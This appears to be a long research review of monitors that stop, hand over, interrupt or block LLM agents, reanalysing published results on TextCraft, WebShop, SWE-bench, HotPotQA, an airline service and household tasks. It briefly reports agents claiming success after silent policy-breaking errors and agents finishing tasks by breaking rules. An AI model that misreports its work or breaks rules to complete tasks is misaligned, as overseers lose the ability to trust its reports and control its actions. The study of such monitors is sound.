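The researchers ran three small open models as agents in two text environments. In TextCraft the agent follows recipes to craft an item, and in WebShop it searches an online shop for a product that matches a request. Each of the six pairs of model and environment had 800 runs, with eight attempts at each of 100 TextCraft tasks or four attempts at each of 200 WebShop tasks.

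A successful run has to survive all six checks, so the thresholds can't be set one at a time. If two checks each let 98% of successful runs through, the two together let 98% through when they stop the same runs, but only 96% when they stop different ones. The researchers therefore searched for a good combination:

1. They set aside 20% of the tasks. For each round, they used the successful runs of these tasks to find the lowest threshold that would let a required share of successes through, with a margin for sampling error.
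2. They allowed six values for that required share at each round, from 85% to 100%, which makes 46,656 combinations.
3. They replayed every combination on another 20% of the tasks. Among those whose success recall was at least 2 points above the target, they picked the one that saved the most tokens.
4. They measured the result on the remaining 60% of the tasks.

They repeated this with 20 random splits of the tasks. The table gives the average share of generated tokens saved and, for comparison, the best result from a single check.

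| Environment and agent | Cascade, 90% recall | Cascade, 95% recall | Single check, 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft, Qwen-2.5-7B | 60.2% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| TextCraft, Llama-3.2-3B | 34.7% | 17.2% | 22.0% |
| TextCraft, Qwen3-1.7B | 47.3% | 26.8% | 29.9% |
| WebShop, Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.9% | 20.6% | 19.2% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 24.7% | 13.6% | 2.8% |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B | 54.9% | 41.5% | 8.3% |

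The abstract's figures of 60.2% and 45.0% are the best of the six, and the averages are 43% and 27%. Results also depended heavily on how the tasks happened to be split. The 45.0% figure has a standard deviation of 12.5 points across the 20 splits, and a team setting up its own monitor has only one split.

Checking a run several times works better than checking it once because the best time to check differs between agents. An early check can cut more of a failing run, but failure may not be predictable yet. For Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.59 after the first round and 0.90 after the third.

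With a target of 95%, a monitor that used only activations saved 41.6% of tokens for Qwen3-1.7B on WebShop, compared with 9.9% for one that used only external signals that take little compute, such as token probabilities and error messages. Adding the external signals to the activations brought no improvement. The external monitor was deliberately simple, so a better one might close some of the gap.

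Average success recall stayed within 2.4 points of the target in every case, but individual splits often missed it. In a separate series with Qwen-2.5-7B on TextCraft, between 1 and 4 of the 20 splits fell below the target, depending on how strict the target was, compared with between 6 and 12 without the 2-point margin. One split with a 97% target had 100% recall on the search tasks but 95.7% on the test tasks. With 46,656 combinations, the search will find some that suit the search tasks by luck. Only checking the finished monitor on fresh runs that include enough successes can guarantee the target.

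The cascade saved a smaller share of tokens in ALFWorld, a harder environment that simulates household tasks in text. At the 90% target, it saved 19.7% of Qwen-2.5-7B's tokens. It saved 4.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, which succeeded in only 106 of 477 runs and so left few successes for setting thresholds. When a round has too few successes to support its threshold, the check in that round stops no runs. This protects the success rate, but the method saves least for agents that fail most, unless the team collects a lot more data.

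### What the lost successes are worth

At 90% success recall, an agent that solves 60% of its tasks drops to 54%, and at 95% it drops to 57%. An agent that solves 20% drops to 18% and 19%, respectively, so a weaker agent loses fewer percentage points at the same recall.

Whether that is a good trade depends on what a solved task is worth compared with an average run. If $s$ is the share of the cost saved and $p$ is the success rate without the monitor, the kills pay for themselves only while a solved task is worth less than

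$$\frac{s}{p \times (1-\text{success recall})}$$

average runs. For the 60% agent and the best result in the table, that is $0.602/0.06$, or about 10 runs, at the 90% target, and 15 runs at the 95% target. Loosening the target from 95% to 90% saves another 15.2% of the cost for another 3 points of success, which is worthwhile only if a solved task is worth less than about 5 runs. With the weakest result in the table, the 90% target pays only below about 4 runs.

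Most useful work is worth more than that. In the earlier shadow test, a run cost $1 and a solved task was worth $20, so even the best of these six results would have lost money.

These calculations leave out the monitor's own cost, which the researchers did not measure, and the cost of the training runs. If a team has no logs and must first pay for 800 training runs, it needs about 1,800 monitored runs to recover that cost at a 45% saving, or about 5,900 at a 13.6% saving.

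The researchers simulated the stops on recorded runs and did not use the saved tokens. They say that using them for retries would need its own end-to-end test. The results therefore show how many tokens the cascade could save if 5% or 10% of successes were lost, but do not show that retries could recover those successes.

### A cheaper monitor for a laptop

AgentStop is meant to save battery power, so Pham and colleagues built it from decision trees, which need little power to run and take token probabilities as input. The monitor checks each run only once, and they trained a separate set of trees for each step at which that check could happen. For the coding agent, checking at step 5 cut wasted energy by 18% to 19% while stopping fewer than 5% of the runs that would have succeeded.

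Results were similar on questions that require web searches. On FRAMES, where a question usually needs several documents, a check at step 5 cut waste by more than 20% with the same limit on lost successes. On the easier SimpleQA, a check at step 3 or 4 cut waste by 25%. The agent answered 62% of the FRAMES questions and 86% of the SimpleQA questions correctly, so losing 5% of those successes would lower the success rate by 3.1 points on FRAMES and 4.3 points on SimpleQA.

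The predictor was not very accurate, with an AUROC between 0.6 and 0.7. With a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, it did no better than guessing, because token probabilities were much the same in successful and failed runs. A team therefore can't assume that token probabilities will help predict failure for its own model.

Pham and colleagues ran every task once, to the end, and used the energy recorded at each step to calculate how much stopping early would have saved. They suggest using the saved energy to restart from a checkpoint or pass the partial work to another model, but they did not do this. They took their savings estimates from curves that show the outcome at every possible threshold on the test runs. A team would probably do a little worse in practice because it has to choose its threshold beforehand.

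In the coding test, the agent could take 100 steps, but no run that went past step 60 succeeded. A plain cap at 60 steps would therefore not have stopped any successful run in this sample. Pham and colleagues rightly left energy used after step 60 out of their calculations so that it wouldn't inflate the savings.

Failure predictors most need to be compared with a plain cap on run length. A cap at the 95th percentile of successful runs keeps 95% of successes, which is the cascade's target at its stricter setting, and it needs no training. In the earlier example of 200 runs, such a cap saved between 5% and 14% of the steps. The main tests compared the cascade with other arrangements of its own checks, and AgentStop with random stops and simpler uses of token probabilities. A cap might have done well in TextCraft, where over a third of the runs finished within two rounds and a failing run could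 last for twenty.

### Learning from other agents' runs

Shi and colleagues built EarlyEval to make benchmarks cheaper to run. It has one predictor for success and one for failure. When either predictor's confidence is high enough, EarlyEval ends the run and records the predicted outcome as the score. On SWE-bench Verified, it ended about 35% of the runs early, predicted 95% of those outcomes correctly and saved 26% of all steps. The agents' measured success rates changed by an average of 1.1 points.

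That last number is a measurement error, not a loss of success. Wrongly predicted successes partly cancel wrongly predicted failures, but a user who needs a bug fixed gains nothing from a prediction that the agent would have fixed it. The results for the failure predictor alone are more relevant to stopping runs early, because every wrong prediction there turns a success into a failure.

| Benchmark | Confidence required | Runs stopped | Trip precision | Steps saved | Success lost |
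|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 14.4% | 96.7% | 15.4% | 0.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.75 | 28.9% | 87.4% | 30.3% | 3.6 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar model | 0.90 | 19.3% | 89.4% | 24.6% | 2.0 points |
| TerminalBench, unfamiliar scaffold | 0.90 | 5.1% | 93.3% | 5.0% | 0.4 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 0.90 | 27.6% | 96.6% | 23.0% | 0.9 points |

At the setting in the first row, the monitor saves about 31 average runs' worth of steps for every success lost. Raising the required confidence to 0.97 gives an even better ratio, saving 11.6% of the steps and lowering success by only 0.2 points. Lowering it from 0.95 to 0.75 doubles the savings but multiplies the loss by seven, and each additional lost success saves fewer than 5 average runs' worth of steps.

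Shi and colleagues collected more than 21,000 finished runs by many agents on these three benchmarks. To test the predictors on one agent, they trained them on the other agents' runs, so the predictors could learn from many earlier attempts at the same tasks. Few working teams have this advantage, because a new bug in a company's code has no earlier attempts to learn from. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictors could also compare the agent's work with the official fix, which a live monitor never has. Removing that comparison reduced the savings only from 26.0% to 24.7%.

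The two TerminalBench rows show that the monitor stopped about a quarter as many runs at the same confidence level when its training data contained no runs with the tested agent's scaffold. Stopping too few runs is better than stopping too many, but a team that replaces its scaffold should expect to retrain the monitor.

Shi and colleagues also simulated the stops on stored runs and did not reuse the savings. They chose the recommended confidence levels after seeing these results, so those levels may look slightly better than they would on new data. They advise against using EarlyEval for final benchmark scores.

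### When researchers really stopped the agents

In *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of stopping agents early. They used four open models in five text environments, with a limit of 40 steps. In the first method, the agent's instructions told it to write "EXIT" when the task was complete or further progress was unlikely. In the second, the same model received the history after every step and answered yes or no when asked whether the run should end, for instance because the agent was going in circles.

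The second version does almost nothing except stop the run, since the agent's instructions stay the same. The table shows success rates with and without it in three environments. BabyAI is a grid world with objects to find, and ScienceWorld simulates school experiments.

| Agent | ALFWorld | BabyAI | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.1% → 20.9% | 41.1% → 16.1% | 8.9% → 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1% → 70.2% | 49.1% → 42.0% | 34.4% → 27.8% |
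| Mistral 7B | 20.9% → 11.2% | 17.0% → 10.7% | 2.2% → 1.1% |
| Mistral 24B | 58.2% → 57.5% | 49.1% → 37.5% | 15.6% → 3.3% |

Success fell in all twelve cases, by a median of about 6 points. The abstract's phrase "only minor drops" fits Mistral 24B in ALFWorld but not in ScienceWorld, where the model lost nearly four fifths of its successes. Early stopping also saved many steps. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, went from 33.4 steps to 9.6 in ALFWorld while losing about 2 points. Each environment has only 90 to 134 tasks, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all twelve cases.

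The exit instruction had less predictable effects because it changed how the agent worked from the first step. With the instruction, Mistral 24B fell from 58.2% to 31.3% in ALFWorld, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at 41.1% in BabyAI. Combining both methods, so that the agent had to confirm any exit the check proposed, usually preserved more success but saved fewer steps. The combination cut Llama 3.1 70B's average in ALFWorld from 19.0 steps to 17.0.

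Lu and colleagues also introduced two measures based on subgoals, the intermediate stages that these environments can detect. *Redundancy steps* are the steps an unsuccessful run takes after it last reached a new subgoal. If it never reached one, all its steps count, and a fully successful run has none. *Progress degradation* compares the share of subgoals reached in two runs of the same task:

$$\text{progress degradation} = \max(\text{progress without exits} - \text{progress with exits},\ 0)$$

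Both are useful descriptions, but neither is enough on its own. Redundancy falls whenever runs get shorter, even if success falls too. For Llama 3.1 8B in BabyAI, redundancy fell from 8.2 steps to 1.6, and success fell by 25 points.

Progress degradation has the same flaw as an uncorrected disruption rate. It counts tasks that went worse the second time and ignores those that went better, so a monitor that never acted would still score above zero. For example, with the combined method, Llama 3.1 70B's average progress in ALFWorld rose from 81.1% to 84.0%, yet its progress degradation was 5.8 points. The difference in average progress is a better measure of harm.

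### Loops in successful runs

Agents that eventually succeed also repeat themselves, so repetition is a less safe reason to end a run than it looks. It was the first item in Lu and colleagues' longer list of exit conditions. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) examined 1,815 runs of the OpenHands coding agent with eight models on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They scored each run by how closely it followed the routes of other successful runs of the same task, and by how orderly its exploring, editing and testing were.

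Of the 1,136 runs that passed the tests, 122 (10.7%) scored so low that the researchers call them "Lucky Passes". In these runs the agent repeatedly broke and repaired things, retried blindly, skipped testing or worked in a confused order. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across models.

The share of successful runs that contain a loop could be lower or higher than 10.7%. It could be lower because a run can be a Lucky Pass for another reason, such as the agent never testing its work. It could be higher because a run with a loop can score well enough overall to escape the label. A monitor that stopped all 122 Lucky Passes would lower the success rate in this collection from 62.6% to 55.9%, and the worst-affected model would lose nearly a quarter of its successes.

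Some repetition is normal in debugging, since an agent may run the same tests after every edit. This is another reason for a loop detector to compare results as well as commands.

Shi and colleagues found that signs of repetition added little to their other features. When they removed the group of features that included repeated actions and stalling, EarlyEval saved 26.1% of steps instead of 26.0%, and its accuracy fell by half a point. Before letting a loop detector end runs, a team should count how often it triggers on the team's own successful runs.

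### A bad run or a hard task

Restarting a run after a monitor predicts failure is likely to help only if the run was going badly, rather than the task simply being hard. This distinction doesn't matter if the monitor ends the run without restarting it.

A monitor can look impressive while knowing nothing about the run. Take the earlier agent that solves half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. Suppose a monitor recognises the hard tasks and gives every run of a hard task the same high score. Of the failed runs, 87.5% are on hard tasks, compared with 25% of the successful ones. The monitor's AUROC is therefore

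$$0.875 \times 0.75 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.875 \times 0.25 + 0.125 \times 0.75) \approx 0.81$$

But if this monitor stops a run of a hard task and restarts it, the new attempt has the same 30% chance of success as the old one, and the team has paid for the abandoned steps. Among runs of the same task, the monitor's AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

In TextCraft, the probes for two of the three agents had AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.86 after a single round. The agent has done very little by then, so much of the signal may be the difficulty of the task. The researchers kept each probe's test tasks out of its training data, so it could not memorise them, but it could still learn what hard tasks look like in general. They ran each task eight times, which gave them the data to compare failures and successes on the same task. For anyone who plans to restart stopped runs, that comparison would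 be more informative than one that pools all tasks.

The feature tests in EarlyEval also don't settle whether its predictions relied on task difficulty. Shi and colleagues lost almost nothing when they removed the task description, but the monitor could still have inferred difficulty from other features that reveal which task the agent is working on. These include the agent's commands, the files it opens, and the size and location of the official fix, and each test left at least one of them in place.

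The restarts in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, described earlier, offer more direct evidence. At its loosest setting, the monitor flagged 194 runs. Of these, 80 (41%) would have succeeded if left alone, and 81 (42%) succeeded after a restart from scratch. We would expect such similar rates if the monitor mostly picks out hard tasks. If it had instead flagged runs that went wrong on tasks of ordinary difficulty, about 129 of the restarts should have succeeded, given the agent's overall success rate. A stricter setting might pick out more runs that have gone wrong.

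A team with several runs per task can make the same comparison before it builds a restart system. It can estimate how likely restarts are to succeed from its other runs of the flagged tasks, as described earlier.

### Handing the task to a stronger model

If a task is too hard for an agent, a more capable model is more likely to complete it than the same agent trying again. Lu and colleagues tried switching models in ALFWorld. Mistral 24B worked until its exit check fired, then Llama 3.1 70B took over for the rest of the 40 steps. They report that this raised success by over 10% compared with Mistral 24B alone.

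Their account of individual tasks suggests a smaller effect. The stronger model, Llama 3.1 70B, completed about 15 tasks after a handover, but Mistral 24B alone had failed only 7 of those, and 2 tasks that Mistral could solve alone were lost. The net gain was 5 tasks out of 134, or just under 4 points. Each step of Llama 3.1 70B also takes more computation than a step of Mistral 24B, so equal steps don't mean equal computation. Llama 3.1 70B had solved 76.1% of the tasks on its own, so a user who can afford it may prefer to start with it.

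Kim and Yoo (2026), in *Atropos*, make the cost argument more directly. They studied three agents that locate or repair bugs. A small, cheap model attempts each task ten times, and for the two agents that only locate the bug, the most common answer is used as the result. Partway through, the monitor merges the ten unfinished attempts into one graph. Each point is a tool call, and a thick line between two points means that many attempts made those calls one after the other. The more the attempts differ, the more widely the graph branches. A neural network uses the graph to predict whether the final result will be wrong, and its predictions were up to 85% accurate halfway through.

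If the monitor predicts failure, the user can stop the run or have an expensive model continue the conversation from that point. Kim and Yoo trained the predictor on truncated recordings of complete runs, and the expensive model took over after a replay of the earlier steps. In the best case, the combined system achieved 74.35% of the expensive model's successes at 23.9% of its cost, or about a third of the cost per success.

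That trade is worthwhile for someone who would otherwise pay for the expensive model and can accept losing a quarter of its successes. But the result doesn't show how much the predictor contributed, because a stronger model will succeed at some of the tasks the weaker one would fail, however those tasks are chosen. A control that handed over the same number of tasks at random would show the predictor's contribution.

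At best, the handovers turned only 27.6% of the predicted failures into successes. Some of the other tasks were presumably too hard for the expensive model as well. In others, earlier mistakes in the conversation may have misled it. Running the expensive model on the same tasks from the start would separate these two explanations and show whether passing on the unfinished work helps.

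## Monitors that interrupt the agent and let it continue

Some monitors interrupt the agent by adding a warning, undoing its last step or blocking an action before it runs. The same agent then continues, whereas a handover gives the task to a different model. Unlike a kill, an interruption can make a failing run succeed or a good run fail, depending on how the agent responds.

*The Intervention Paradox*, by Vasudev and colleagues at the AI company Writer, includes one example of interruptions spoiling a correct answer and one of them fixing a wrong answer. When asked which Cantonese slang term can mean "ghost man" or a Westerner, an agent correctly answered "Gweilo" at its first step. A critic model objected three times, and the agent ended up replying in Chinese characters, which was marked wrong. On another question, the agent first named the wrong singer, and the objections prompted it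 to research the question and find the right one.

### The break-even equation

Let $p$ be the share of tasks the agent fails without the monitor (earlier formulas used $p$ for the success rate). Let $r$ be the recovery rate and $d$ the disruption rate. Vasudev and colleagues write the monitor's effect as

$$\text{change in success} = p\,r - (1-p)\,d$$

which is zero at the break-even point

$$p^* = \frac{d}{r+d}$$

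Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and the monitor recovers 20% of the failures and disrupts 10% of the successes. The recoveries add 8 percentage points to the success rate and the disruptions subtract 6, so success rises by 2 points. If a better model fails only 20% of the tasks and the monitor's two rates stay the same, the recoveries add 4 points and the disruptions subtract 8, so success falls by 4 points. Vasudev and colleagues therefore recommend running a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor, and deploying the monitor only if the failure rate $p$ is above the break-even rate $p^*$ by a safety margin.

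The equation is true by definition, because $p\,r$ is the share of all tasks that the monitor recovers and $(1-p)\,d$ is the share it disrupts. If all three figures come from the same pilot, checking whether $p$ exceeds $p^*$ is the same as checking whether more tasks succeeded with the monitor than without it. The equation adds information only when a team applies $r$ and $d$ to a different failure rate, such as after upgrading the agent.

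That step is risky because even an idle monitor has an apparent recovery rate and disruption rate, as shown earlier. For an idle monitor, the break-even point $d/(r+d)$ equals the agent's own failure rate $p$. The earlier agent with a 60% success rate had an apparent recovery rate of 37.5% and an apparent disruption rate of 25%, so its break-even point is 40%. If a team applied those rates to harder tasks with a 70% failure rate, the equation would predict a gain of almost 19 points from a monitor that does nothing.

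### An accurate critic that did harm

The critic in the study is a small language model that reads the run and estimates the probability that the agent's action will lead to failure. On recorded runs, its AUROC was 0.94. When the estimate passed 0.6, the software either undid the step and warned the agent, or only warned it. The warning ended with "Please reconsider your approach." Vasudev's team tested both responses with the critic's raw probabilities and with probabilities calibrated to match how often runs fail.

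Three agents worked on 100 HotPotQA questions and on 30 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that use tools. Two of the agents also attempted 202 household tasks in ALFWorld. The table gives success rates averaged over up to three passes.

| Benchmark and agent | No monitor | Undo | Undo, calibrated | Warn | Warn, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |
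| HotPotQA, Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 54.7% | 51.3% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% | 36.7% |
| GAIA, GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 27.8% | 23.3% | 31.1% |
| GAIA, Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 10.0% |
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| ALFWorld, GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.0% | not tested | not tested |
| ALFWorld, Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 6.9% | 8.6% | 7.8% |

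The abstract's figures, a 26-point drop for one model and almost no change for another, are for undoing steps on HotPotQA. On GAIA, MiniMax lost 30 to 34 points. The GAIA test had only 30 questions, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 12 points or more, but all twelve results with a monitor were below the baseline.

MiniMax mostly failed by never answering. On HotPotQA, the share of its runs without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. One of Qwen's runs shows how this can happen. The agent immediately identified which star of *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*, but the critic flagged a problem, so the agent searched, and the critic flagged a problem with the search too. The agent used all 18 of its steps without submitting its original answer.

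Vasudev and colleagues partly blame the number of interruptions. Calibration cut them from 2.5 to 0.7 per task for GLM but only from 2.8 to 2.7 for MiniMax. The success rates don't support that explanation very well, because GLM did no worse on HotPotQA with uncalibrated undoing than with no monitor. The interruptions seem to have hurt MiniMax but not GLM.

The one clear gain came from giving Qwen uncalibrated warnings on ALFWorld, and it was 2.8 points, or about six more tasks out of 202. Its one-sided p-value is 0.014, but it is the largest of Qwen's four gains on that benchmark. If 0.014 is uncorrected, like the p-values in the paper's tables, correcting for four comparisons raises it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain as directional evidence.

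### Timing, thresholds and wording

A critic that chooses good moments to intervene should do better than random interruptions at the same rate. On HotPotQA, Qwen solved 57% of questions without interruptions, 51% with the critic and 49% with random interruptions. The 2-point difference between the critic and random interruptions is too small to show that the critic's timing helped, though it doesn't rule out a modest benefit.

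Changing the threshold didn't rescue the critic either:

| Threshold | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 51% | 43% | 51% | 54% | 52% | 48% |

All six results are below 57%, but their order is probably mostly noise. A higher threshold should cause fewer interruptions, yet success was lower at 0.9 than at 0.7. In the main results, the same setup at 0.6 also scored 54.7%. The sweep is weak evidence that 0.7 is the best setting.

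Vasudev and colleagues found that every disruption was on a task the unmonitored agent had solved in its first two steps, and they advise against interrupting that early. The advice is sensible for questions an agent can answer at once, but they sorted the disruptions by when the unmonitored run finished, not by when the critic intervened. On a benchmark where most correct answers come in the first two steps, most disruptions would be on such tasks regardless of when the critic intervened. With a rule that intervened only after step 5, the agent scored 53% on HotPotQA, 2 points higher than with the critic but still 4 below the baseline.

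On ALFWorld, interrupting the agent later removed the gain. Qwen solved 5.8% of the tasks with late warnings, the same as without a monitor, and 4.3% with late undoing. Its household tasks take many steps, so interrupting early may leave the agent time to recover.

More detailed feedback helped one agent and hurt another. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation of the problem in place of the standard warning, Qwen's success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

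### How much of the disruption was ordinary variation

The study repeats its baselines but doesn't subtract ordinary variation between runs from its recovery and disruption rates. One of its tables allows a rough correction. It gives the success rate if the agent made two complete attempts at each question and a perfect judge chose the better one. If the agent solves a question with probability $q$, the second attempt raises the chance of success by $q(1-q)$. A monitor that never intervened would appear to recover the question with that same probability, and would appear to disrupt it equally often.

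The table also gives the success rate if the monitor undid steps only in runs that would otherwise fail, from which we can calculate how many questions it recovered. Adding the drop in success to that number gives how many it disrupted. The figures below are for calibrated undoing on HotPotQA and are calculated from these published results. They assume that both attempts were unmonitored.

| Agent | Recovered, per 100 questions | Disrupted, per 100 questions | Expected in each direction from an idle monitor |
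|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 7.7 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 4.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 |

Ordinary variation could account for all the disruptions with GLM and Qwen. The estimate for Qwen is uncertain because a smaller comparison in the appendix found that a second attempt adds 5.3 points, not 11.0. If the lower figure is right, ordinary variation would account for about half of Qwen's disruptions. MiniMax's losses are far too large to be explained by ordinary variation.

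After the correction, all three agents recovered fewer failures with the monitor than they would have by trying again. Vasudev and colleagues' recommendation, based on the same figures, is compatible with this result. When disruptions outweigh recoveries, they recommend spending the extra compute on several complete attempts and choosing among them. That requires a way to recognise the better answer, and the perfect judge they assume doesn't exist. On questions with one right and one wrong attempt, a language model that saw only the answers did little better than guessing.

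### Does the pilot rule work?

The pilot on ALFWorld found a disruption rate of 56%, but Qwen solves only 5.8% of these tasks, so three passes over 50 tasks would produce about nine successes. If five of those nine failed with the monitor, the rate would be 56%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 86%.

Ordinary variation could explain the whole 56%. If the ICC (the between-task share of the variance) were 0.40 and the agent failed 94% of its tasks, the earlier formula would give the same rate for a monitor that does nothing. With an ICC of 0.30, close to the values in EVA-Bench, the formula gives 66%.

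The published results don't show which value applies. Qwen's three baseline passes on ALFWorld scored 5.9%, 5.4% and 5.9%, which suggests little variation, but three passes are too few for a useful estimate. Its passes with the monitor varied more, and their spread, pooled over the four versions, implies that if one monitored pass solved a task, a second pass of the same version would fail it nearly 60% of the time. This estimate is also imprecise, but it shows that a rate of 56% could arise without any difference between the arms. Comparing two baseline passes task by task would have answered the question.

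The rule predicts the study's own GAIA results poorly. In the pooled counts for HotPotQA and GAIA, Qwen has a recovery rate of 17% and a disruption rate of 22%, so its break-even failure rate is 56%. Qwen failed 81% of the GAIA questions, so the equation predicts a gain of about 10 points. But all four versions of the monitor lowered its success, by 4 to 10 points. For GLM, the equation predicts a gain of about 11 points, but its success fell by 3 to 11 points.

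The rates themselves may be part of the problem. The counts behind them imply that GLM solved 28% of its tasks without the monitor, but it solved 70% on HotPotQA and 34% on GAIA. Any mix of the two benchmarks would give a rate between 34% and 70%, so the counts can't describe matched tasks as the paper defines them.

A 50-task pilot can still detect a collapse like MiniMax's, but it can't show that a monitor is safe. In one pass on HotPotQA, Qwen's result changed on 18 of 100 questions. At that rate, a 50-task pilot has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a monitor that actually lowers success by 5 points would appear harmless or helpful about one time in five. A second pass without the monitor would show how many results change anyway, but measuring a small effect requires the larger tests described earlier.

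### Blocking an action that breaks a rule

Blocking an action can raise success when the action would have ruined the task. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, studied this in a simulated airline's customer service. The airline's software cancels any reservation on request, even when the written policy forbids it. The agent gets no error message and reports success, but the database is now wrong. Silent errors of this kind made up 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures.

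Such failures also occur on AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, where Advani found that false successes made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly report completion. A critic that relies on the agent's account is likely to miss them, whereas a program can check the database.

Reddy and colleagues put four such checks, called gates, between the agent and the airline's software. The cancellation gate, for example, looks up the fare, the booking time, the insurance and whether the passenger has flown any part of the trip. If the policy forbids the cancellation, the gate blocks the call and returns the reason to the agent, which can then try something else.

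Over 50 tasks with five runs each, success rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, a gain of 12.4 points (95% interval 4.0 to 21.2). With 15 new runs per task in each arm, it rose from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, with the chance of solving a task in all five runs rising from 8% to 26%. The replication makes it unlikely that the gain came from a lucky set of runs, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show that the gates would work as well on new ones.

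The gain was largest where the gates intervened:

| Tasks | Without gates | With gates | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 on which a gate blocked something | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 points |
| 24 on which no gate did | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 points |

Reddy's team sorted the tasks by what happened in the gated runs, the biased method described earlier under live comparisons. Here it picks out tasks on which the gated runs were going badly, so the real gain on those tasks may be larger than 19.2 points. The interval for the other tasks includes zero.

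It is less clear which gate produced the gain. All 161 blocks by the cancellation gate were correct, compared with only 2 of 42 by a gate for baggage changes, and Reddy and colleagues attribute almost the whole gain to the cancellation gate. But when they removed it from a set of five gates, success fell by only 2 points, and removing any of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points. If the cancellation gate were responsible for a 12-point gain, removing it should lower success by more than 2 points. These differences are probably mostly noise, so they can't show which gate helped. One task provides more direct evidence for the cancellation gate. In it, the customer gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation, and the agents solved the task in all 16 runs with the gates but in at most 1 of 16 without them.

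A stronger model, GPT-5.2, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. The interval on that 10.4-point gain ran from 0.4 to 20.8 points, and there was no replication. Agents did not always recover after being blocked. On one task, GPT-4o-mini kept hitting the same gate and failed all five runs.

The gates didn't help where the tools already reject forbidden actions. In a retail version of the benchmark, successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, partly because a faulty gate blocked corrected attempts. On a test of function calling, success was 52.5% without the gate and 51.0% with it, but the gate never blocked anything in 200 tasks, so the two conditions were effectively the same.

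The study also doesn't separate the effect of the block from the effect of the message that came with it. Reddy and colleagues suggest comparing messages that give the specific reason with a generic rejection. They didn't test whether stating the same rules more forcefully in the agent's instructions would have worked, although that seems unlikely to help when a customer lies about the facts.

### Paying for safety with completed tasks

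In the airline test, breaking the rule made the task fail. But an agent can often finish its task by breaking a rule, and in those cases preventing violations may lower the completion rate. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o-mini.

Their monitor represents the state at each moment as a few facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It uses 30 recorded runs per task to learn how often the robot moves from one state to another, then calculates the chance that the rest of the run will stay safe. If that chance is below a threshold, the monitor either stops the run or describes the risk to the agent and lets it continue. The last column is calculated from the published rates.

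| Response | Safety threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed | Completions lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 40.6% | 59.4% | none |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.9 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.1 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.3 |
| Describe the risk | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.4 |

The strictest setting removed 94% of the unsafe runs, but also five sixths of the completed tasks. Stopping runs at random would lose about 1.5 completed tasks for every unsafe run prevented, and the monitor's stops were only moderately better than that. Describing the risk to the agent lost far fewer, at 0.4 completed tasks per unsafe run prevented. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did not compare these descriptions with a general reminder to be careful, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on the prediction.

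For some rules, the completion rate alone is misleading. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reported both the tasks completed and the tasks completed without a violation. Its system has the agent write a plan, checks the plan against formal rules, and blocks any later action that would break a rule. When an action is blocked, the agent can see from the plan what it can do instead.

On 43 tasks from Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% without a guard, but only 11.6% without breaking a rule. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%, all without a violation. Soteria therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by five but increased the number completed without a violation by three. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the rules matter to the user. One rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, and skipping that check often does no damage.

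On the airline benchmark, Soteria raised the same model's completion rate from 64% to 88%, at two and a half times the cost per task. Much of that may come from planning instead of blocking. The study tested this by adding the blocking monitor last, to agents that already had checked plans:

| Agent, airline tasks | Completed, before → after | Completed without a violation, before → after |
|---|---|---|
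| GPT-5.4-mini | 54% → 60% | 50% → 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% → 62% | 38% → 62% |

GPT-5.4-mini's 6-point gain in completed tasks is a difference of three tasks out of 50 in a single pass. A 6-point difference could easily be chance, since the system's success rate had a standard deviation of 3.6 points in a separate series of five passes with a smaller planning budget. Gemini's gain in tasks completed without a violation is much larger.

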